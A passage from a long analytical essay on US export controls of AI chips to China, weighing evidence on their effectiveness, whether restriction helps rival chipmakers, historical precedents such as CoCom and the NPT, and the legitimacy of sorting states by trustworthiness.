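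The effect on China as a whole could be small even if the controls work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the formula implies that losing all its rented compute, a quarter of its total, would put China about a month and a half further behind (log(1/0.75)/log 10 = 0.125 years). A developer that lost three-quarters of its own compute would fall about seven months further behind (log 4/log 10 = 0.6 years). Comparing developers would therefore be a much better test of the controls than tracking the national average.

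Early reports fit the view that controls leak. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published a week after the rule took effect, relays reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, had postponed releases for lack of chips and that Asian data centres had spare capacity. The article suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months. But data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can't have had its full effect yet. American developers had made their models harder to copy, which could widen the gap independently of the rule.

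An unchanged lag would need equally careful interpretation. Chinese companies might use gaps in the rule by renting from many small data centres or from ones in the United States. If so, their compute wouldn't have fallen, and the test wouldn't show whether chips matter. DeepSeek's V5 could provide cleaner evidence in 2027. If DeepSeek does train it on Huawei chips and it is no further behind than V4 was, the claim that Chinese developers depend on American chips will be much harder to defend.

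## The argument that restrictions shift advantage to rivals

Some critics accept that the chip controls have slowed China but still want them loosened. They argue that a country cut off from American chips will learn to make its own, while the American companies that lost its business will have less to spend on staying ahead. If they are right, the controls could eventually give China the advantage Washington hoped to deny it. The fifth premise of the case for trust-based access would then fail for chips, even if nobody trusts Beijing.

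The argument combines four claims that depend on different facts.

| How restriction could help a rival | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Lost sales shrink the supplier's research budget | The supplier can't sell the same chips to someone else, and it spends less on research as a result |
| A protected home market feeds rival chipmakers | Their factories can expand, and their government would otherwise have let the imports in |
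| Developers move to the rival's software and standards | They would have stayed with American software if they could buy American chips, and they won't easily return |
| Third countries buy elsewhere | Another supplier has comparable products to spare |

Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia also stood to earn billions from sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was thinking of software and standards as well when he said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

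The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has focused on research budgets. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars of disruption to companies including Nvidia and ASML. It also points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The essay draws on Triolo's work with the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, and Triolo works for a consultancy whose clients do business in China.

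Chinese officials warned in November 2026 that further limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The warning is weak evidence for or against the argument, because China's government would still have reasons to object to the controls even if it thought they were helping Huawei.

### Chips now or factories later

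Suppose a rival makes 1 unit of compute in year 0. If the supplier sells to it, the rival imports another 5 units every year and its own output grows by 30% a year. If the supplier refuses, the imports stop, but the rival's chipmakers gain the customers who would have bought imported chips, and output grows by 60% a year. The rival's supply of new compute in year t is 5 + 1.3^t with imports and 1.6^t without them.

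| Year | New supply with imports | New supply under denial | Total since year 0 with imports | Total since year 0 under denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 34.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 52.6 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 69.9 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 110.0 | 111.4 | 291.5 |

Denial greatly reduces the rival's chip supply at first, but the rival's yearly supply is higher with denial than without it from year 5, and its total supply is higher from year 7. The faster chips go out of date, the more the yearly figure matters relative to the total.

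Whether denial is wise depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to decide which country leads. In year 4, denial leaves the rival with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had, but by year 10 it leaves the rival with 2.6 times as much. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore still want opposite policies if they expect decisive AI at different times.

The growth rates matter just as much. If denial raises the rival's growth only to 45%, the crossovers come in years 7 and 10, and if it doesn't raise growth at all, there are none. Holding imports at 5 units also favours the critics' argument, because a customer who buys each new generation of chips gets more compute every year. If imports also grow by 30% a year, 60% growth at home doesn't lead to a crossover until year 9, or year 11 for the total.

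Nobody has measured how much the controls have sped up Chinese chip production, but there are reasons to doubt that they have doubled its growth rate. Extra customers can raise a chipmaker's output only if it can get the tools and parts, and Huawei is short of memory rather than buyers. The policy most likely to backfire would be refusing to sell China chips while selling it the machines and memory to make its own.

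The model also leaves out what happens to the chips the rival doesn't get. If the supplier's factories are already at full capacity, those chips go to another customer. When 5 units go to American data centres instead of the rival's, the gap between the two countries widens by 10.

### Lost sales and research budgets

The best evidence on American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list, comparing them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry from three years before the listing to three years after.

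Between 2010 and 2022, 250 listings affected 156 American suppliers, whose share prices quickly fell about 2.5% below what the wider market would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. They also stopped selling to many Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Three years later, they had not made up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

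These are serious losses, but the study didn't measure research spending. The suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had not changed much. Research could still have suffered, because the job losses may have included engineers.

The study also covers a different market from today's. Its data on company accounts end in 2022, most of the listed customers made telecommunications, transport or electronic equipment, and a company that lost such a customer had trouble finding another. Nvidia has since had no trouble finding other customers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, and only about 2% of that ($2.4 billion) came from licensed sales to China. *Why U.S. Technology Controls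 Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) puts the Chinese share of Nvidia's sales in 2022 at more than 20%.

Nvidia isn't short of money for research, either. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, almost 12 times what it earned from the licensed Chinese sales, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.

Nvidia has lost more than its actual sales suggest, because Chinese companies would buy far more if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Supporters of the controls reply that demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell anything it makes to someone else. The US government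 also seems to have been concerned about scarcity. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 barred exports that would reduce the capacity available to American customers, and it capped shipments to China at half the volume shipped to US customers.

Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon accept that the point about scarcity holds in the short run. But they argue that the size of the future market still matters, because a company deciding whether to develop a chip for 2030 considers who will be able to buy it. They cite a large body of economic research finding that companies invest more in innovation when they can sell to a bigger market.

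Nvidia's plans suggest that the effect is currently small. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly through long-term deals for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia made these commitments even though its sales forecast excluded data-centre chips for China. It might have committed even more if the Chinese market were open, but a company that expected to fall behind for lack of customers would be unlikely to expand this fast.

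So the claim about research budgets is weak for makers of leading AI chips as long as the boom lasts, but stronger for companies that depend more on China and have fewer other buyers. Almost half of Qualcomm's 2025 sales, for example, were to companies headquartered in China, so extending the controls from AI chips to phone chips could hurt American research much more than the current rules do.

### What Beijing did with the H20 and H200

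If Washington's controls were what protected Huawei's home market, lifting them should have exposed Huawei to competition. Washington tried this twice.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier American limits, and it was mostly useful for running models rather than training them. The US government banned its export to China in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the government had reversed the ban by August, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. But China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

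In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a better chip than the one previously offered to China. The January 2026 rule required independent testing in the United States and checks on buyers, and chips imported for testing faced a 25% tariff. Trump's decision followed trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Huang, so it is hard to say how much the argument about Chinese competitors influenced it.

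The US approved ten Chinese companies as buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing let in very few. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told developers that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. By November, according to people who spoke to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping later that month without giving a reason, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports.

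The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Chinese companies badly want them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. Beijing accepted a severe shortage rather than let its companies buy freely from Nvidia.

Beijing's import policy weakens the argument that American sales would hold Huawei back. Beijing lets in the chips its own industry can't yet match and reserves much of the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. In the model, imports slowed the rival's growth from 60% to 30%. A government that rations imports can avoid most of that slowdown while still gaining compute from the chips it lets in.

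Critics can reasonably reply that Beijing may ration American chips because it learned from the controls not to depend on them. If so, the restrictions did help Huawei. But the damage would be hard to undo. Beijing has seen Washington ban the H20, permit it, and use chip sales as a bargaining tool, and another policy change would not restore its confidence.

China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, directed large amounts of state money and engineering talent to the sector, according to a newspaper commentary reproduced by Today in the Markets. The controls may also have helped the industry. State money could build factories but couldn't easily make Alibaba or Tencent choose an inferior chip, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had preferred Nvidia.

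Research on earlier controls supports this. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the restricted lists formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so the new suppliers seem to have replaced American ones. But the data cover only the number of suppliers, not the quality of their products. A company that replaces an Nvidia processor with a slower Chinese one has the same number of suppliers but less computing power.

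Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that the controls had encouraged innovation within China. CEPA describes research that similarly found that controls on goods with military and civilian uses between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Both results fit the critics' argument, but more innovation across many industries doesn't show that China can make leading AI chips any sooner, since those still depend on scarce lithography machines and memory.

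The controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, but it is less clear that they have greatly increased how many chips those companies can make. Selling more American chips now would do little to reverse either effect as long as Beijing controls how many can enter China.

### Software that locks developers in

Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Critics fear that the controls will push Chinese engineers to make the switch, and that their work will improve Huawei's software enough to attract other developers.

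Something like this happened with phones. After the United States restricted Huawei in 2019, the company lost access to important American software and developed its own operating system. Lind and Mastanduno describe Huawei as arguably stronger than before and, out of necessity, a challenger to Google and Apple. But Huawei already had a huge number of phone customers it could move to the new system. It has far fewer AI chips to offer, and their software is still a weak point.

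Beijing's preference for running models on Chinese chips may gradually solve this problem. Running a finished model is easier to adapt to new hardware than training one, so engineers can start there. They will get this practice whether or not Washington sells China the H200, but plentiful Nvidia chips for training would give them less reason to move training to Chinese chips.

Leaks in the controls have a similar effect. A developer who trains on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips still writes for CUDA, so stricter enforcement would push more developers towards Huawei. Supporters of stricter enforcement should count this as a drawback. But keeping Chinese developers on American software is only useful to Washington if it brings in money or gives Washington leverage over them. Washington can't use that leverage often, because each time it cuts developers off, it gives them more reason to switch.

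The claim about software is plausible, but for now it is mostly a forecast. It would matter much more if developers outside China began writing software for Huawei's chips, which they are unlikely to do until they can buy enough of them.

### When customers can go elsewhere

Export restrictions can shift business to companies in third countries, and the classic example is American satellites. After allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the US munitions list in 1999. Even selling parts to a European ally then required an arms export licence. European manufacturers saw an opportunity. Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and several of these satellites were launched on Chinese rockets. American companies' share of the market fell. Congress allowed the president to relax the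 controls in 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the munitions list the next year.

The controls were not the only cause. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s cut demand for satellites, and market shares vary a lot anyway because so few large satellites are sold each year. But the case does show that when a supplier restricts a product its allies can also make, it risks losing sales to them without keeping the product from the buyer. China still got its satellites by buying them from European companies.

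Chinese buyers have responded to American export restrictions by turning to suppliers in other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American companies selling to Chinese firms on US export control lists had higher revenue after those firms were listed, especially companies from countries allied with the United States. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

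The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was designed to keep restrictions from shifting sales to rival suppliers. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. As long as members kept to the lists, a Soviet buyer couldn't get from a West German company what an American one had refused to sell.

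Members didn't always keep to the restrictions. In the 1980s the American government discovered that Toshiba and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused such requests, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Members also asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and the Soviet Union stole technology it couldn't buy.

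It is hard to say how much CoCom achieved. In 1978 the official who had directed the Defense Department's export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the first gives a much shorter lead than the second for about the same time. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls probably mattered but put more weight on the Soviet economy's inability to make good use of the technology it obtained.

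CoCom is also evidence that a protected market doesn't automatically produce a strong rival. Soviet chipmakers had no Western competitors at home for four decades and still fell behind, because they kept copying designs that were out of date by the time they had mastered them. Lind and Mastanduno warn against expecting the same of China, whose companies are much better at adopting and improving foreign technology. They also think today's coalition is weaker, because America's allies trade more with China than they did with the Soviet Union and see China as less of a threat.

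AI chips are currently more like the goods CoCom controlled than like satellites. The companies that design and make the best chips, and those that build the machines needed to make them, are all in places that cooperate with Washington. Huawei makes too few chips to meet Chinese demand, so a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre operator that dislikes the American rules has nowhere else to buy in bulk. Models are different because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight one, although customers' reaction to the June 2026 order doesn't yet show a lasting change.

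A buyer who stays because there is no alternative may leave as soon as one appears. Washington's treatment of third countries could therefore lose American suppliers customers later, particularly if it makes friendly countries apply for licences, as the satellite rules did. Controls aimed narrowly at China give third countries less reason to look for another supplier than the Diffusion Rule did.

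### Paying companies to accept stricter controls

Bloomfield and Gordon think the worst policy is to alternate between strict and loose controls. When controls are loose, China legally stockpiles equipment and rents advanced chips, and when the controls tighten, American companies lose sales they had planned on.

The model supports their concern. Suppose the supplier sells the rival 5 units of chips every second year, starting in year 0. Because the rival can't be sure of the next delivery, it keeps building its own industry at the 60% rate. By year 4 it has 30.8 units in total, almost as many as with steady imports. By year 7 it has 89.9, more than under either steady policy.

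Bloomfield and Gordon attribute this instability to a change in who funds research and buys chips. In 1960 the US government paid for 65% of American research and development, and for several years it had been the only buyer of semiconductors. Companies had little reason to fight export controls imposed by their biggest customer. In 2024 the government's share was 19%, and companies such as Nvidia had far more to gain from lobbying for sales to China.

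One proposal would combine stricter controls with tax credits for research in the industries that lose sales. If a toolmaker spends 15% of its revenue on research and a new control costs it $2 billion in sales, its research budget might fall by $300 million. A credit of about that size would keep the research going and weaken the company's motive to lobby against the control.

The obvious objection is that the public would pay some of the world's richest companies to obey the law. Bloomfield and Gordon reply that the government can design the credits to reward additional research rather than profits. That answer is fair for smaller suppliers with few other customers, but it is much less convincing for Nvidia, which already has more cash than it chooses to invest. Officials would also have to estimate each company's losses, which every company would have a reason to exaggerate.

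Tax credits also wouldn't stop Huawei from gaining customers, or Chinese developers from learning to use its chips. Stable controls would at least avoid giving China periodic shipments while it builds up its own industry. They would have drawbacks, but they would still delay China because companies there can't easily replace what they lose. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule on rented compute "sets everyone back in China", even though he had more reason to say it would fail.

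## Who is entitled to judge which states are trusted

Even if the chip controls worked perfectly and American officials put every country in the right group, a Malaysian data-centre owner could still ask who gave those officials the authority to classify countries. That question is about legitimacy rather than effectiveness, just as a judge's right to try a case is separate from her skill in deciding it.

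The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A rule that binds others needs a fair basis, such as their consent or an impartial author.
2. A supplier state gains or loses by how it sorts its customers, so it judges its own case and is not impartial.
3. The states it sorts have not consented.
4. The sorting therefore has no authority over them, even when its verdicts are right.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) explain in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that legitimate authority gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether they think a particular rule is good. If Malaysia's government agrees that smuggling chips to China is dangerous, it has a reason to stop the smugglers whatever Washington says. If it disagrees, according to this objection, an American list gives it no reason to stop them except fear of the consequences.

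### When refusing becomes coercion

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a country doesn't need authority over another to refuse to sell to it. A shopkeeper who won't sell a knife to an angry customer isn't claiming authority over him. People may sometimes even withhold what they owe. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, cites Plato's example of a man who goes mad and then asks for his dagger back, and the philosopher Brian Barry's view that rich countries may withhold resources they owe to a government that violates basic human rights or spends vast sums on arms. If Barry is right, rich countries may surely also withhold chips, which they don't owe.

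This reply works for a simple refusal. People who decide whether to lend their car also judge their own case, and nobody objects. But supplier states do more than refuse. As a rough test, a measure is coercive if it leaves someone worse off than they would be if the supplier had refused to export its goods.

| American measure | Refusal or coercion? |
|---|---|
| Denying a Chinese company a licence to buy B200 chips | Refusal |
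| Selling chips to a Malaysian company that agrees to limit its rentals to Chinese firms | Refusal with a condition, which the buyer can decline |
| Requiring a new licence for chips the Malaysian company already owns | Closer to coercion, because the buyer paid for them under other terms |
| Threatening import restrictions on countries that "tolerate evasion" | Coercion, because the penalty falls on unrelated trade |
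| Threatening penalties for using Huawei's chips | Coercion, because it punishes trade with another seller |

Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a translated essay by the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, recounts that in May 2025 the US Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. After Beijing protested, the department softened its press release to a warning about risks but left the guidance unchanged. Its legal argument was that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence. That gives Washington a complaint against Huawei, but a much weaker claim over a Malaysian company that wants to use a Chinese chip.

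Coercion needs a justification that refusal doesn't. A serious enough danger can provide one, but somebody has to decide whether the danger is that serious, which again raises the question of who is entitled to judge.

A refusal can also have the force of a rule if nobody else sells the product. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak states freely consent to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), because staying outside would harm them too much. A Brazilian data-centre operator that accepts American conditions is in a similar position, since Huawei has too few chips to offer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the legitimacy objection is stronger for chips than for models.

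Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, rejects the first premise, arguing that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and nobody agreed to them under fair conditions. A supplier state could use this argument only if it could show that sorting states by trustworthiness does good, so its right to sort them would depend on the disputed evidence about whether restrictions work.

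### Rawls on which societies deserve equal treatment

The philosopher John Rawls offered a principled basis for treating states differently. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, described five kinds of society:

- **Liberal peoples** have reasonable constitutional democracies.
- **Decent peoples** are not liberal, but they respect human rights, leave other peoples in peace and give their members a substantial role in political decisions.
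- **Outlaw states** refuse to follow reasonable principles in dealing with others.
- **Burdened societies** are too poor or too troubled to build good institutions.
- **Benevolent absolutisms** honour human rights but give their people no meaningful say.

Liberal and decent peoples treat each other as equals. Tan explains that liberal peoples must therefore accept decent peoples as members in good standing, not just leave them alone, and may not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make them change. On this view, it would be wrong to deny AI chips to a decent people just because it isn't a liberal democracy. But Rawls thought that as long as outlaw states existed, other peoples should keep some nuclear weapons and make sure that outlaw states didn't get any. The same reasoning would support denying them AI that is useful in war.

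Country Group D:5 includes both Haiti and North Korea, but Rawls would probably have called Haiti a burdened society and North Korea an outlaw state. In his view, well-ordered peoples may defend themselves against outlaw states but have a duty to help burdened societies, so a rule that restricts both alike must be wrong for one of them.

Critics object that Rawls's procedure is unfair. In his thought experiment, representatives of different peoples choose the principles that will govern them all, but only liberal and decent peoples have representatives. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* argues that this denies everyone else equal respect. Rawls can fairly answer that outlaw states shouldn't help choose the rules they break, but this doesn't justify excluding burdened societies, which have done nothing wrong.

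Tan criticizes Rawls for protecting peoples rather than persons. Under Rawls's view, a decent people that denies its members free expression can still be entitled to toleration, which does little for the members it silences. Freeman (2006) defends Rawls, arguing that liberal peoples are not entitled to impose liberties that a decent people can't endorse, provided it respects human rights and seeks the common good. If such a government wanted to buy chips, Freeman would probably not count its censorship against it, while Tan would give more weight to the people it censored.

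In *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Buchanan (2000) argues that Rawls overlooked the global basic structure, the rules and institutions that shape how countries fare, and that principles of justice apply to it. If he is right, states that supply chips would have to justify the arrangement that gave them control over chips, as well as their choice of customers.

Rawls sorts societies into five categories but does not name a body to decide which category a state belongs in. Even governments that accepted all five categories would disagree about whether China is an outlaw state or whether the United Arab Emirates is a benevolent absolutism.

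### Who the judges answer to

Buchanan and Keohane's article concerns institutions such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. They reject the idea that such institutions need every state's consent, because requiring it would give tyrannies a veto. They presume that an institution is illegitimate if rights-respecting democracies don't consent to it. But even the consent of every democracy would not be enough, because democratic governments answer to their own citizens and may neglect the interests of foreigners.

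"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" proposes three main tests. An institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and it should act in line with its stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these standards and to argue for different ones. The more tests an institution passes, and the better it passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

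American export rules come from one government, so the tests apply to them only by analogy, but the tests are still useful. The rules do badly on the test of whether behaviour matches stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the IMF in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. The exemption for Emirati ministries looks similar. Cui also notes that Washington had long called export controls a non-negotiable security matter, but at talks in London in June 2025 it agreed to lift several restrictions while China agreed to process export licences. A government may reasonably accept a small danger in return for a larger benefit, but it then can't claim that danger alone decides who gets access.

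The record on openness is mixed. BIS publishes its chip rules and gives reasons for them. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that global institutions adapt the American practice of inviting comments on proposed rules, but BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. The government was less open about access to the most capable models, since it had not published its framework by mid-October. Buchanan and Keohane would treat a persistent refusal to provide such information as grounds for presuming illegitimacy.

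An accountable body must also answer to people who can penalise it for failing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers to Congress and American courts, but a Malaysian data-centre owner affected by its decisions can do little beyond complaining.

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) suggests a remedy in its proposal for preventive war. A state that wanted to attack first would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body judge the results. If the council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. States that had supported or opposed the attack would face sanctions if the review went against them.

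A similar procedure for AI could have helped in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Fable's flaw was. An impartial review could have established who was right, and an official who expected one might have been more careful. The review would have had to come after the government acted, though, because a government that really faces a dangerous model can't wait for a committee.

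Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of the democratic coalition. They thought China and Russia would see it as a hostile alliance, and that the backlash could damage cooperation on trade and climate. A coalition that controlled AI access would have the same problem. It would also have to decide whether its own members were still democratic, and few would want to raise that question about the United States.

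### The nuclear precedent

Governments have sorted each other by access to a dangerous technology before. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

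The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967, a cutoff that has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Mao's China qualified because it had tested one in 1964, while democratic India did not because it first tested in 1974. But a date is hard to manipulate, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge a state's character. Almost every state eventually joined the NPT, so it has a kind of consent that American chip export rules lack.

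India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested five more devices in May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh (1998), a senior adviser to India's prime minister, argued his government's case for the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear deterrence should work for the West but not for India. He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the privilege of the five recognised nuclear states permanent while they were still modernising their arsenals. He also accused China of passing nuclear technology to Pakistan without being punished for it. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and demanded either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

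Unfairness alone doesn't show that India's bomb was a good idea. Pakistan tested its own devices about two weeks after India did. Graham and Shaw (1998) noted that the treaty had been extended partly because more nuclear-weapon states were expected to harm international security. A writer in Himal, a South Asian magazine, denied that principle had anything to do with India's tests and argued that the country was already safer than it had been ten years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security and to a strong public desire for international recognition.

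In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from their usual refusal to export nuclear goods to countries that didn't put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. Supplier states had formed the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Supporters of the exemption pointed to India's record of not spreading nuclear technology. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

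Reputation had counted for more than membership, though Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. Pakistan sought the same treatment and was refused. The difference wasn't arbitrary, because Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China then agreed to sell Pakistan more reactors anyway, claiming an older agreement covered them.

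Supplier states could conclude that an exemption might bring a holdout under some of the rules it had rejected for decades. India could conclude that building the capability and guarding it well might bring more benefits than signing the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get civilian technology saw India get that technology without signing or giving up its weapons. Singh's complaint about two classes of state was never resolved, but India had less reason to make it after moving up from the lower class.

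States that Washington ranks for AI access have behaved much as India did. The UAE bargained for a better place on the lists, and Singapore defended its record without objecting to being judged on it. A supplier can therefore expect fewer complaints from states that can hope to move up, even if the ranking is no fairer.

### What governments and publics say

China officially rejects ranking states by trustworthiness. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it claimed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for respect for sovereignty and for help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity. In July 2026, President Xi repeated the call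 for shared rules and technical standards. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The complaint about ideological lines applies more to Anthropic's argument for a democratic lead than to American law, which now treats the UAE's armed forces more generously than companies in democratic Brazil. China has also used the kind of supplier power it criticises. In October 2025 it claimed control over some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare-earth technology. Cui calls this a restrained response to American rules and says it doesn't discriminate in principle. China and the United States suspended their newest measures for a year that November.

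Many countries with little AI industry of their own support the principle of equal access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China and supported by the United States, that called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The resolution isn't binding, and a government gives up little by endorsing a vague principle.

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. Surveys can measure only the belief. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three to regulate AI effectively.

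| | Trust (median) | Don't trust (median) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The most trusted of the three powers has the fewest frontier models to withhold. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. The answers partly reflect general feelings about each power. In Turkey, for example, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

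Pew asked about regulating AI, so its results don't show whether people would accept any of the three as a judge of other states. Pew also published the results eight months before the June 2026 shutdown. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* still relied on them, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

Trust varies widely between countries around these medians. At least six in ten people in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, and at least half in each country also trusted the United States. These views matter for enforcement because BIS depends on local customs officers and companies to stop diversion. The governments of Indonesia and Kenya may find it easier to justify a rule against smuggling to their voters than one that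 treats China as an enemy.

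## Rules based on conduct and verification

A rule against chip smuggling applies to people's conduct, regardless of where they live. Supplier states could write all their access rules that way. Whether an operator could buy more chips would depend only on whether it kept its existing chips where it said they were, protected them to a set standard and admitted inspectors. The same conditions would apply to a Malaysian company, an American company's Malaysian subsidiary, and ministries in Berlin and Abu Dhabi.

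American rules already include some conduct-based conditions. For example, G42 and Humain had to accept security and reporting requirements, and sellers must document how a data centre checks its customers. But BIS mostly uses lists of countries to decide who must meet which conditions. A purely conduct-based system would drop the lists, so suppliers would depend much more on being able to check whether buyers kept their promises.

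### How detection lowers the trust threshold

Inspection lets a supplier deal with a state it trusts less. In the first worked example of the trust threshold (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), cooperation made sense if the other side was at least 67% likely to be trustworthy. Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a breach early enough for the supplier to stop deliveries and end up no worse off than under mutual defection. S, the payoff from being exploited, then rises to 1 on average, halfway between 0 and 2, and the threshold falls to

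(2 − 1) / ((2 − 1) + (4 − 3)) = 0.5.

Suppliers need better detection when the stakes are higher. If an undetected breach is worth −8 to the supplier, a 50% chance of catching it lowers the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.83. The supplier would need a 90% chance to lower it to 0.5.

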